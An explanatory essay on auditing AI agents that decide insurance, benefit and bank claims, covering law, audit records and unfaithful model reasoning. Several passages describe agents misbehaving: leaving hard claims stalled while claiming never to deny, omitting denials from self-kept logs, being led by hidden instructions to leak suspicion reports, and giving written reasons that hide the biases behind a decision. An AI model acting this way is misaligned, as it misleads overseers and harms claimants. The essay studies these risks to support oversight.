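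The parents whom the tax office selected had to document their childcare costs, and they could lose the whole year's benefit if they couldn't prove a small part of those costs. Suppose a family had €10,000 of costs, a benefit that covered 90% of them, and no proof for €400. A proportionate correction would be 90% of €400, or €360, but the office could demand the full €9,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which shut them out of normal repayment plans.

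Biased selection and full recovery made each other worse. Suppose 10% of families in two groups have such a gap, but the tax office checks 20% of one group and 5% of the other. With full recovery, the average loss per family is 0.20 × 0.10 × €9,000 = €180 in the first group and €45 in the second. With proportionate recovery, the averages are €7.20 and €1.80. The first group still loses four times as much, but the difference falls from €135 to €5.40 per family.

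A parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The Dutch state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

### A notice that an honest person can answer

Broe's case shows why a notice has to reach the applicant before the organisation acts on its suspicion. The U.S. Department of Labor expects states to make and document reasonable attempts to contact the claimant, including by email or phone if they have the details. Before making a decision, states must also tell the claimant about any conflicting information and allow time for a reply. The written decision must give the facts, the reason, the legal basis, the possible penalties, and how and when to appeal. The Department also requires plain language and methods likely to reach people with limited English.

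The agent's letter should tell the claimant exactly what doesn't match, for example that her invoice shows £4,200 but the garage gave a total of £1,200 when the insurer called on 10 March. If the letter says only "we could not verify your documents", an honest claimant has to guess what is wrong. Given the details, she might be able to explain that the garage did more work a week later and issued a new bill. The agent should ask her about the difference and list several things that could settle the question, such as the original invoice, a bank record or an inspection of the car. It should also give her a deadline, explain what happens if she misses it, and include the number of a person who can extend it.

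If a letter tells a claimant only that a detector gave her garage invoice a score of 0.83, all she can say in reply is that she didn't change anything. When a detector is the only source of doubt, the agent should first look for something she can respond to, such as a conflict between the invoice and the garage's records.

If the organisation doubts a claimant's identity, its notice might go to an identity thief. It should therefore use contact details it already trusts and avoid revealing the personal data it has on file. The real person still needs a chance to respond. Guidance from the U.S. Department of Labor (2022) requires states to act quickly, give the person notice and a chance to provide information, and then issue a written decision.

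A claimant's silence is weak evidence, because they may be ill or may never have received the letter. The department allows states to stop further payments if a claimant ignores a request after a clear warning, but a failure to reply doesn't prove that earlier payments were wrong. An agent can record that it still lacks evidence, but it shouldn't treat the missing reply as an admission.

### When a bank cannot explain

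Banks have to report suspected money laundering to the authorities, and telling the customer about the report can be a crime called tipping off. In the UK, it carries up to two years in prison if the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation. American law also forbids banks from telling the people involved about a report.

These laws don't stop a bank from explaining an ordinary failed identity check. The bank can usually tell an applicant that her passport photo was blurred or that her address didn't match. EU rules on basic bank accounts require banks to give a specific written reason for a refusal, unless giving it would conflict with national security, public policy or money-laundering rules.

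Withholding reasons can also reveal that a bank has reported an applicant. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants and has reported 50 of them. If only those 50 get a letter without reasons, the letter reveals the report. If another 450 get the same letter, each recipient has only a 10% chance of being among the 50, but the bank has kept those 450 from correcting possible mistakes. It would be better to give every refused applicant a true reason based on their documents whenever this is safe.

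The agent that writes to customers shouldn't have access to suspicion reports, because a persistent customer or a hidden instruction might get it to disclose one. It also shouldn't invent a harmless reason for a refusal. A trained employee who can see the report should decide what the bank may disclose. A second person should review the refusal, because the applicant can't challenge evidence she doesn't know about.

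### Laws on automated refusals

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a purely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can give her own view, contest the decision, and demand that a human intervene. The rules are stricter for health data, such as the data in medical claims and prescriptions.

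In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had argued that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. An insurer would therefore take a legal risk if it let an agent label claims "probable fraud" and the employee deciding them nearly always accepted the label.

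In a February 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy has to give the information to a court or regulator, which then decides what the customer may see.

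In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 to make clear that the contract exception can apply even when a person could have made the decision.

The UK has already loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main changes in this area took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now make most serious decisions automatically, but they must tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and have a person intervene. Tighter limits remain for health data and other sensitive information. A British motor insurer may therefore be able to let an agent refuse a claim, as long as these safeguards work in practice. A decision counts as purely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement, and quickly clicking to approve an agent's recommendation may not count as meaningful.

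Several American states have stricter rules for health insurers. Since January 2025, California has barred AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed clinician can make that decision. Texas introduced a similar ban on automated refusals in September 2025, and Arizona has required a medical director to review such denials personally since July 2026. These laws mainly concern whether a patient needs treatment, so they may not cover an agent that rejects a hospital bill because it looks forged. The Texas law expressly allows automated systems for fraud detection.

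### Approving alone but never denying alone

Many of these concerns point to a simple rule that an agent may approve a claim by itself, but a person must make every adverse decision. Adverse decisions include denials, reductions, suspensions, demands for repayment and allegations of fraud. The rule leaves judgements about honesty to people, and it suits insurance and benefit payments, where a wrongful refusal often does more harm than a wrongful payment, as in the earlier cost calculation.

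The rule is less suitable for prescriptions and bank accounts, where a wrong approval can do serious harm, so the agent's power to approve also needs limits.

The rule may also be too strict for simple refusals. If a policy ended a year before the accident, having a person reread the file may add little. The U.S. Department of Labor permits an automated finding of overpayment if the claimant has had proper notice and hasn't replied, and the employer or another party has supplied enough information to establish the amount. It never permits an automated finding of fraud. An insurer could allow automatic refusals in similarly clear cases, provided the applicant can easily reach a person. It shouldn't do so when the refusal depends on whether a document is genuine or an applicant is honest.

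Requiring human review doesn't guarantee a careful decision, as Michigan's investigators showed. A reviewer can satisfy the rule by skimming the agent's summary, without calling the garage.

The most serious objection to forbidding an agent to deny claims is that it can leave them undecided indefinitely. It could approve the easy claims within minutes and leave the rest in a queue. People whose documents can't be verified would probably make up a large share of that queue, yet the organisation could truthfully report that its agent had never denied a claim. An applicant can appeal against a refusal, but while her claim is pending she often has no decision to appeal against.

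Some laws limit delay. If an American state questions the eligibility of someone already receiving unemployment benefits, it generally has to decide by the end of the following week or keep paying. British insurance contracts made since May 2017 include an implied duty to pay within a reasonable time, allowing for time to investigate, and a claimant can seek damages if the insurer breaches that duty.

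A new claim has no earlier approval to rely on. If the organisation automatically paid new claims that were still undecided at the deadline, forgers could try to overwhelm the reviewers. It seems safer to let the applicant treat a missed deadline as a refusal and appeal to someone outside the review queue. If she has an urgent need, the organisation can make a part payment in the meantime.

The organisation also has to count the claims that are still waiting. Suppose it settles 60 of 100 claims in an average of ten days and still hasn't decided the other 40 after 90 days. A report on only the settled claims would give an average wait of ten days, but the average across all 100 is already 42 days and still rising.

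## Records that let others check a decision

One reviewer might skim the agent's summary before clicking "deny", while another calls the garage first. Nobody can later tell their refusals apart unless the organisation's systems recorded what each reviewer did.

A decision is auditable if someone who took no part in it can establish from records what the agent received and checked, what the agent and its reviewers did, and whether they followed the rules in force at the time. An explanation alone doesn't make a decision auditable, because a refusal letter can give a clear reason that no record supports. An auditable decision can still be wrong, but nobody can confirm that a decision was correct if the agent kept no records.

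### What the record should hold

| Item | What it lets others check |
|---|---|
| The original file and its hash | Whether the disputed file is the one the applicant sent |
| The text the agent read | Whether the software misread a digit or picked up hidden words |
| Versions of the model, prompts and rules | Whether the approved set-up decided the case |
| Each tool call, with the full question and reply | Whether the agent asked the right question |
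| The evidence and threshold behind each flag | Whether there was a specific reason for suspicion |
| The options available to the agent | Whether it could have asked for more evidence before refusing |
| What the human reviewer opened and did, and for how long | Whether the review could have caught a mistake |
| Letters to the applicant and her replies | Whether she had a chance to answer |

A cryptographic hash, the kind that digital signatures use, is a fingerprint of a file's contents. The insurer should compute the hash on upload, before any software converts the file or strips its metadata. It should also send the hash to the applicant as a receipt, because an insurer that holds the only copies of the file and the hash could replace both.

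Developers sometimes update a model without renaming it, so its name isn't enough to identify it. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation study, identifies the exact snapshot of its model and stores every complete prompt and raw response, the values the software extracted and the action that followed. When the software couldn't read a response, it could ask the model again up to twice. If a claims agent worked like this, its first answer might be an approval that the software failed to read and its second a refusal, and a record of only the last answer would leave out the approval.

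Each reason in the record should also point to its evidence. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, built a system that ties every statement about what an agent did to a recorded tool call and its result, rather than to the agent's own summary. If the system can't carry out a check, it reports "not verified". The researchers tested it on 36 computer tasks where some of an agent's five attempts had succeeded and others had failed. It ranked a successful attempt first, or tied for first, on 30 tasks, compared with 24 for a verifier that used the same model but only scored the transcripts. The tasks did not involve insurance, but a claims agent could use the same method to link "the garage's total is £1,200" to a particular phone call.

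### Who writes the record

Suppose an agent denies three claims but logs only two. The log looks the same as if the agent had denied only two, so nobody can discover the third denial from the log alone. Zhao (2026) proves more generally, in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, that a reliable test can't approve a log that would look the same if a violation had been left out of it.

Vendors offer tamper-evident logs, in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one so that later changes can be detected. A log that nobody has altered can still be incomplete. Zhao cites a test in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in logs that an agent's software kept about itself. Checking the hashes revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

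The payment system can keep a second record of approvals, separate from the agent's log, because every payment goes through it. A denial moves no money, so the insurer needs something else to compare with the log, such as the upload server's list of claims received. Every claim on that list should have a payment, a refusal letter or a place in the queue. The comparison would also reveal claims that the agent had left undecided without telling anyone.

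An insurer may assure a regulator that "a person reviews every refusal". Under Zhao's definition, nobody can audit that statement until it names the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed to check it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The insurer could say instead that before every refusal in March, a handler opened the applicant's original file, as version 3 of its claims policy requires. The file server records who opened each file, and the agent can't edit that log.

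If the server's log is complete, one refusal without a matching entry disproves the statement. Supporting the statement takes far more work, because the auditor has to match every refusal to an entry. If the server lost a day's log, the verdict for that day is "undecidable", since a missing entry doesn't show that the handler skipped the file. The agent should treat an applicant whose garage has closed the same way, because missing garage records don't show that the claim is false.

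### A disputed invoice

In the earlier example, an insurer told a claimant that her garage invoice showed £4,200 but the garage had given a total of £1,200. Suppose she replies that the invoice is correct, the insurer pays only £1,200, and she complains to an ombudsman. The insurer's record contains these invented entries:

| Time | Written by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 09:12 | Upload server | Invoice received, with its hash |
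| 3 March, 09:13 | Text extraction software | Invoice 1187, total £4,200 |
| 10 March, 11:02 | Phone system | Agent asks for the total of invoice 1178, and the garage answers £1,200 |
| 10 March, 11:03 | Agent | "The garage's total is £1,200, so the invoice is unreliable" |
| 10 March, 11:05 | Letter system | Letter asks the claimant about the difference |
| 24 March, 15:40 | Claims software | Handler opens the agent's summary but not the call, and approves £1,200 after 41 seconds |

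The ombudsman first computes the hash of the claimant's own copy. It matches, so both sides are discussing the same file. The extracted number and total also match the page. The phone system's entry shows that the agent swapped two digits and asked about another customer's invoice. When someone calls again about invoice 1187, the garage confirms £4,200, and the insurer owes the claimant another £3,000.

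The refusal would have looked sound if the phone system had kept only the garage's answer. If the agent had written the entry itself, it might have recorded the number it meant to ask about. A handler who never opened the call had little chance of noticing the swapped digits, though the 41 seconds don't prove carelessness, because some decisions are easy.

### Why a model's written reasons may mislead

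The agent's written reason in this example was wrong, but it probably led to the decision. A written reason can also be true but have little influence on the decision.

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this text faithful if it identifies all the factors that mattered and correctly describes how they led to the answer. The text often doesn't do this. The paper cites experiments from 2025 in which researchers planted a suggested answer in the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the suggestion about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, and Barez and colleagues note a criticism that such tests can overstate the problem.

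*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a case in which a misleading hint changed a model's answer while its written reasoning stayed nearly the same. A fraud score at the top of a claim file could influence an agent's decision in the same way. The agent might then cite an ordinary irregularity in a payslip and never mention the score.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that written reasoning is more reliable when the model can't reach the answer without it. It also cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. An agent may need written steps to work out a complicated benefit, but judging that a receipt "looks wrong" takes few steps, so the agent may write its explanation after it has already decided.

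The most relevant evidence comes from *Biases in the Blind Spot*, in which Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven models pairs of applications for jobs, loans and university places. Each pair was meant to differ in one detail. The researchers looked for details that changed decisions more than chance would, but that the models cited in at most 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

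Across 2,500 synthetic loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern in one and decided that good credit outweighed them in the other. Anyone who read only one of these answers would see a normal financial judgement.

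The study also found that writing style affected decisions in ways the models did not mention. Two of Google's Gemma models approved loan applications written in a formal tone more often, by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Those two and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured applicants who seemed more proficient in English, by between 2.1 and 4.8 points. The models were deciding on credit, not forgery, but the findings make it more plausible that an agent would treat people who write in a second language differently.

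The method can find only influences that a person or a model proposes for testing. A language model wrote the paired versions, and some may have differed in more than the intended detail, although a quality check removed 42% of the details proposed for testing. When the researchers planted secret biases in a model, the method detected 85% of them.

Despite this evidence, many researchers treat written reasoning as an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on the technique, and found that 21.7% of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, relied on it in this way for their methods or safety arguments.

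A claims record should keep the agent's written reasoning as an output, not as proof of what caused the decision. A reason that cites evidence is still useful because others can check it, for example by adding up an invoice's figures. But if two claimants send invoices with the same mistake and the agent refuses only one, the reason it gives may be true, but it doesn't explain why the agent treated the two claims differently.

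### What a replay can show

An auditor replays a case by running the same model version repeatedly on the stored file, prompts and tool outputs to see how often it reaches the same decision. If 19 of 20 replays approve a claim that the agent originally refused, the refusal was probably a fluke, and the insurer should reconsider it.

A replay can't recover what happened inside the model the first time, and it is impossible if the developer has withdrawn that version of the model. It also repeats any mistake in the stored evidence. In the case of the disputed invoice, every replay would use the garage's answer about the wrong invoice, and nearly all would probably reach the same wrong conclusion, which only the new phone call could correct.

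The auditor can also change one detail, such as the claimant's name, and compare the results. Basu and Chakraborty found that even a change of punctuation can reverse a decision, so one changed answer proves little. If the agent refuses the claim 70% of the time under one name and 50% under another, the auditor needs about 93 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A real bias may not show up in one person's case. If the 3.7-point difference by religion came entirely from decisions that flipped in the same direction, changing the applicant's religion would change only about one decision in 27.

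### Attested evaluation bundles

An auditor may not trust an organisation to report which model and rules it used. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes that the computer's hardware supply evidence of which ones were used. The design is for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications, with a human panel making the decisions. The paper reports no tests of the design.

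The design depends on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that even the company running the machine can't normally read or alter.

1. The agency's software computes a hash of the original file, H_orig.
2. It strips out hidden text, metadata and anything else a reader wouldn't see, and computes a hash of the cleaned text, H_can. A separate report lists suspicious content, including possible instructions to the model.
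3. The processor measures what the protected area has loaded, including the model, the scoring rubric and the prompt template. It signs this measurement, M, in a report, A. An outside verifier compares M with a list of approved versions that the agency signed and published earlier as hashes.
4. Inside the protected area, the software hashes the model's full input as H_I. The model scores the application, and the software hashes the output, O, as H_O.
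5. The protected area adds a trusted timestamp, τ, and signs everything before it leaves. The agency stores the result in a log that exposes later deletions.

The signed evidence is

E = {H_orig, H_can, H_I, H_O, M, A, τ, O}

and the bundle is E together with its signature. An auditor can use it to confirm that the agency evaluated the file the applicant submitted, that the approved model and rubric were loaded, and that nobody changed the output afterwards.

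Bicakci states that none of this shows the evaluation was fair or correct. A biased model's scores would still carry valid signatures. The evidence also depends on the processor's manufacturer keeping its signing keys safe and on the hardware having no serious hidden flaws.

A claims agent would need some additions. The software cleans the file outside the protected area, so an auditor has to repeat that step to check that it removed nothing important. The paper puts the report of suspicious content in the bundle but omits it from the formula for the signed evidence, E, which should include the report's hash. A claims agent also calls garages and queries databases, so the bundle would have to include its questions and the replies. Otherwise an auditor could confirm that the agent received "£1,200" but couldn't see that it had asked about the wrong invoice.

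An organisation could also run a case several times and keep the answer it prefers. If an agent refuses a valid claim in 10% of runs, an insurer that runs the claim ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one refusal, and that refusal would come with a valid bundle. The protected area should number every run so that an auditor can see if any are missing.

### Checking one case and checking groups

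A complete record of a case can show whether the insurer followed its rules for that applicant, but checking whether honest members of one group face more suspicion than those of another requires a random sample of many cases and data on who belongs to which group. The UK's benefits department lacked most of that data.

In July 2026, an amendment to the EU's AI Act made it easier to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. The new Article 4a, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets organisations that use AI systems, as well as those that develop them, process such data when strictly necessary for this purpose. The added permission for users doesn't oblige them to look for bias.

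The organisation may use the sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate for the purpose. It must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, if not earlier, and it can't give other parties access to it. This protects applicants, but it means that an outside auditor can't check the results by taking a copy of the data.

### Secrecy and outside access

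Organisations often resist disclosure because it could help people cheat. DWP published a transparency record for its Universal Credit advances model in December 2025, but withheld the model's architecture, name and version, its training data, the checks on whether that data was complete, and how often the department uses the model. It cites section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects law enforcement.

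Some of this secrecy is justified, because a fraudster who knew the inputs and their weights could adjust a request to get a lower score. A version number or a check for missing data seems much less likely to help a fraudster, and auditors need both.

According to the record, claimants can appeal as usual, with no separate process for the model. Since the department hides the source of each referral even from reviewers, claimants probably don't learn it either. The system could still store the source for auditors while hiding it from reviewers.

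Different people could have different levels of access:

| Who | What they could see |
|---|---|
| Applicant | The facts that counted against her and the evidence for them, unless the law forbids it |
| Public | Error rates by group, numbers of refusals, and waiting times |
| Outside researchers | Results of tests that they write and the organisation runs |
| Regulator or court | The full record, including thresholds and weights |

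An organisation can also prove that it hasn't changed a rule while keeping the rule secret. As in Bicakci's design, it publishes a hash of the rule in advance, and a court can later compare the rule with the hash. A short secret needs extra protection. If an insurer published the hash of a payment limit between £0 and £5,000, a forger could find the limit almost instantly by hashing every whole number in that range. Adding a long random number to the rule before hashing it prevents this.

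Amsterdam's Smart Check shows how outside testing can work. Lighthouse Reports got the code and documentation through a records request, and city staff ran the journalists' tests and returned totals. The results covered eight demographic splits, three datasets, and the model before and after the city corrected it.

The journalists had to trust the city not to invent the numbers, though they saw no sign that it had. A city could reduce the need for trust by publishing a hash of its dataset before it receives the tests. An auditor with legal access could later check the data against the hash and rerun the tests. The city would also have to preserve the exact data, which Amsterdam did not fully do.

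Access doesn't help when an organisation has never done the analysis. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

### What European law requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)". Zhao points out that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular dispute. Under Articles 19 and 26, developers and users of these systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is short for a benefits dispute, which can concern earnings from years earlier, as many Robodebt cases did.

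These duties don't apply yet. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the July amendment postponed most rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Under the text that Future of Life Institute reproduces, a high-risk system in use before the rules for it take effect is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities have separate provisions.

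Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, so it would cover many agents that decide benefit claims. It also lists credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. It doesn't list motor or home insurance claims, or the routine comparison of a bank customer's face with a passport photo. An agent that issues prescriptions may count as a medical device and fall under the later date.

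The Act's exception for detecting financial fraud is part of the entry on credit scoring, so a benefit office couldn't use it to exempt an agent that decides eligibility just because the agent also looks for forged documents. The Act's introductory text also says that fraud detection in financial services shouldn't count as high-risk where EU law provides for it. An insurer that uses an agent to check garage invoices probably has no logging duty under Article 12.

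Article 86 applies when an organisation uses a high-risk system from Annex III to make a decision that seriously affects someone. That person has a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*).

This right has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the European Commission's *Article 86* places it in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are postponed to December 2027, and it is uncertain whether anyone can rely on the right before then. The research project AlgoSoc notes that the right matters only where the GDPR doesn't already provide a right to an explanation.

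The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation must let people effectively challenge a decision. The model's written reasoning could fail that test even if it were clear, because it may leave out what mattered to the decision. The claimant with the garage invoice needed to know which invoice number the agent had asked about.

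### What insurance supervisors require

In August 2025 the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, issued an opinion on insurers' AI systems that the AI Act doesn't class as high-risk. EIOPA expects insurers to keep records that make results traceable and reproducible, to be able to explain outcomes, and to provide human oversight, in proportion to the risk.

In December 2023, the US association of state insurance regulators adopted a model bulletin on AI. In states that adopt it, regulators expect insurers to have a written programme for governing AI, including AI used for claims and fraud detection, and to provide documentation on request. British rules require insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly and not to reject them unreasonably, whether or not they use AI.

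None of these rules specifies a detailed record for each claim, so an insurer must decide what to store and for how long. Decision records contain medical and financial details, and data protection law forbids keeping them longer than necessary. An insurer could reasonably keep them for as long as the applicant can still sue, which is usually six years for a contract claim in England. If the insurer then keeps only the hashes of the submitted documents, an applicant who saved her own copies can still prove what she sent.
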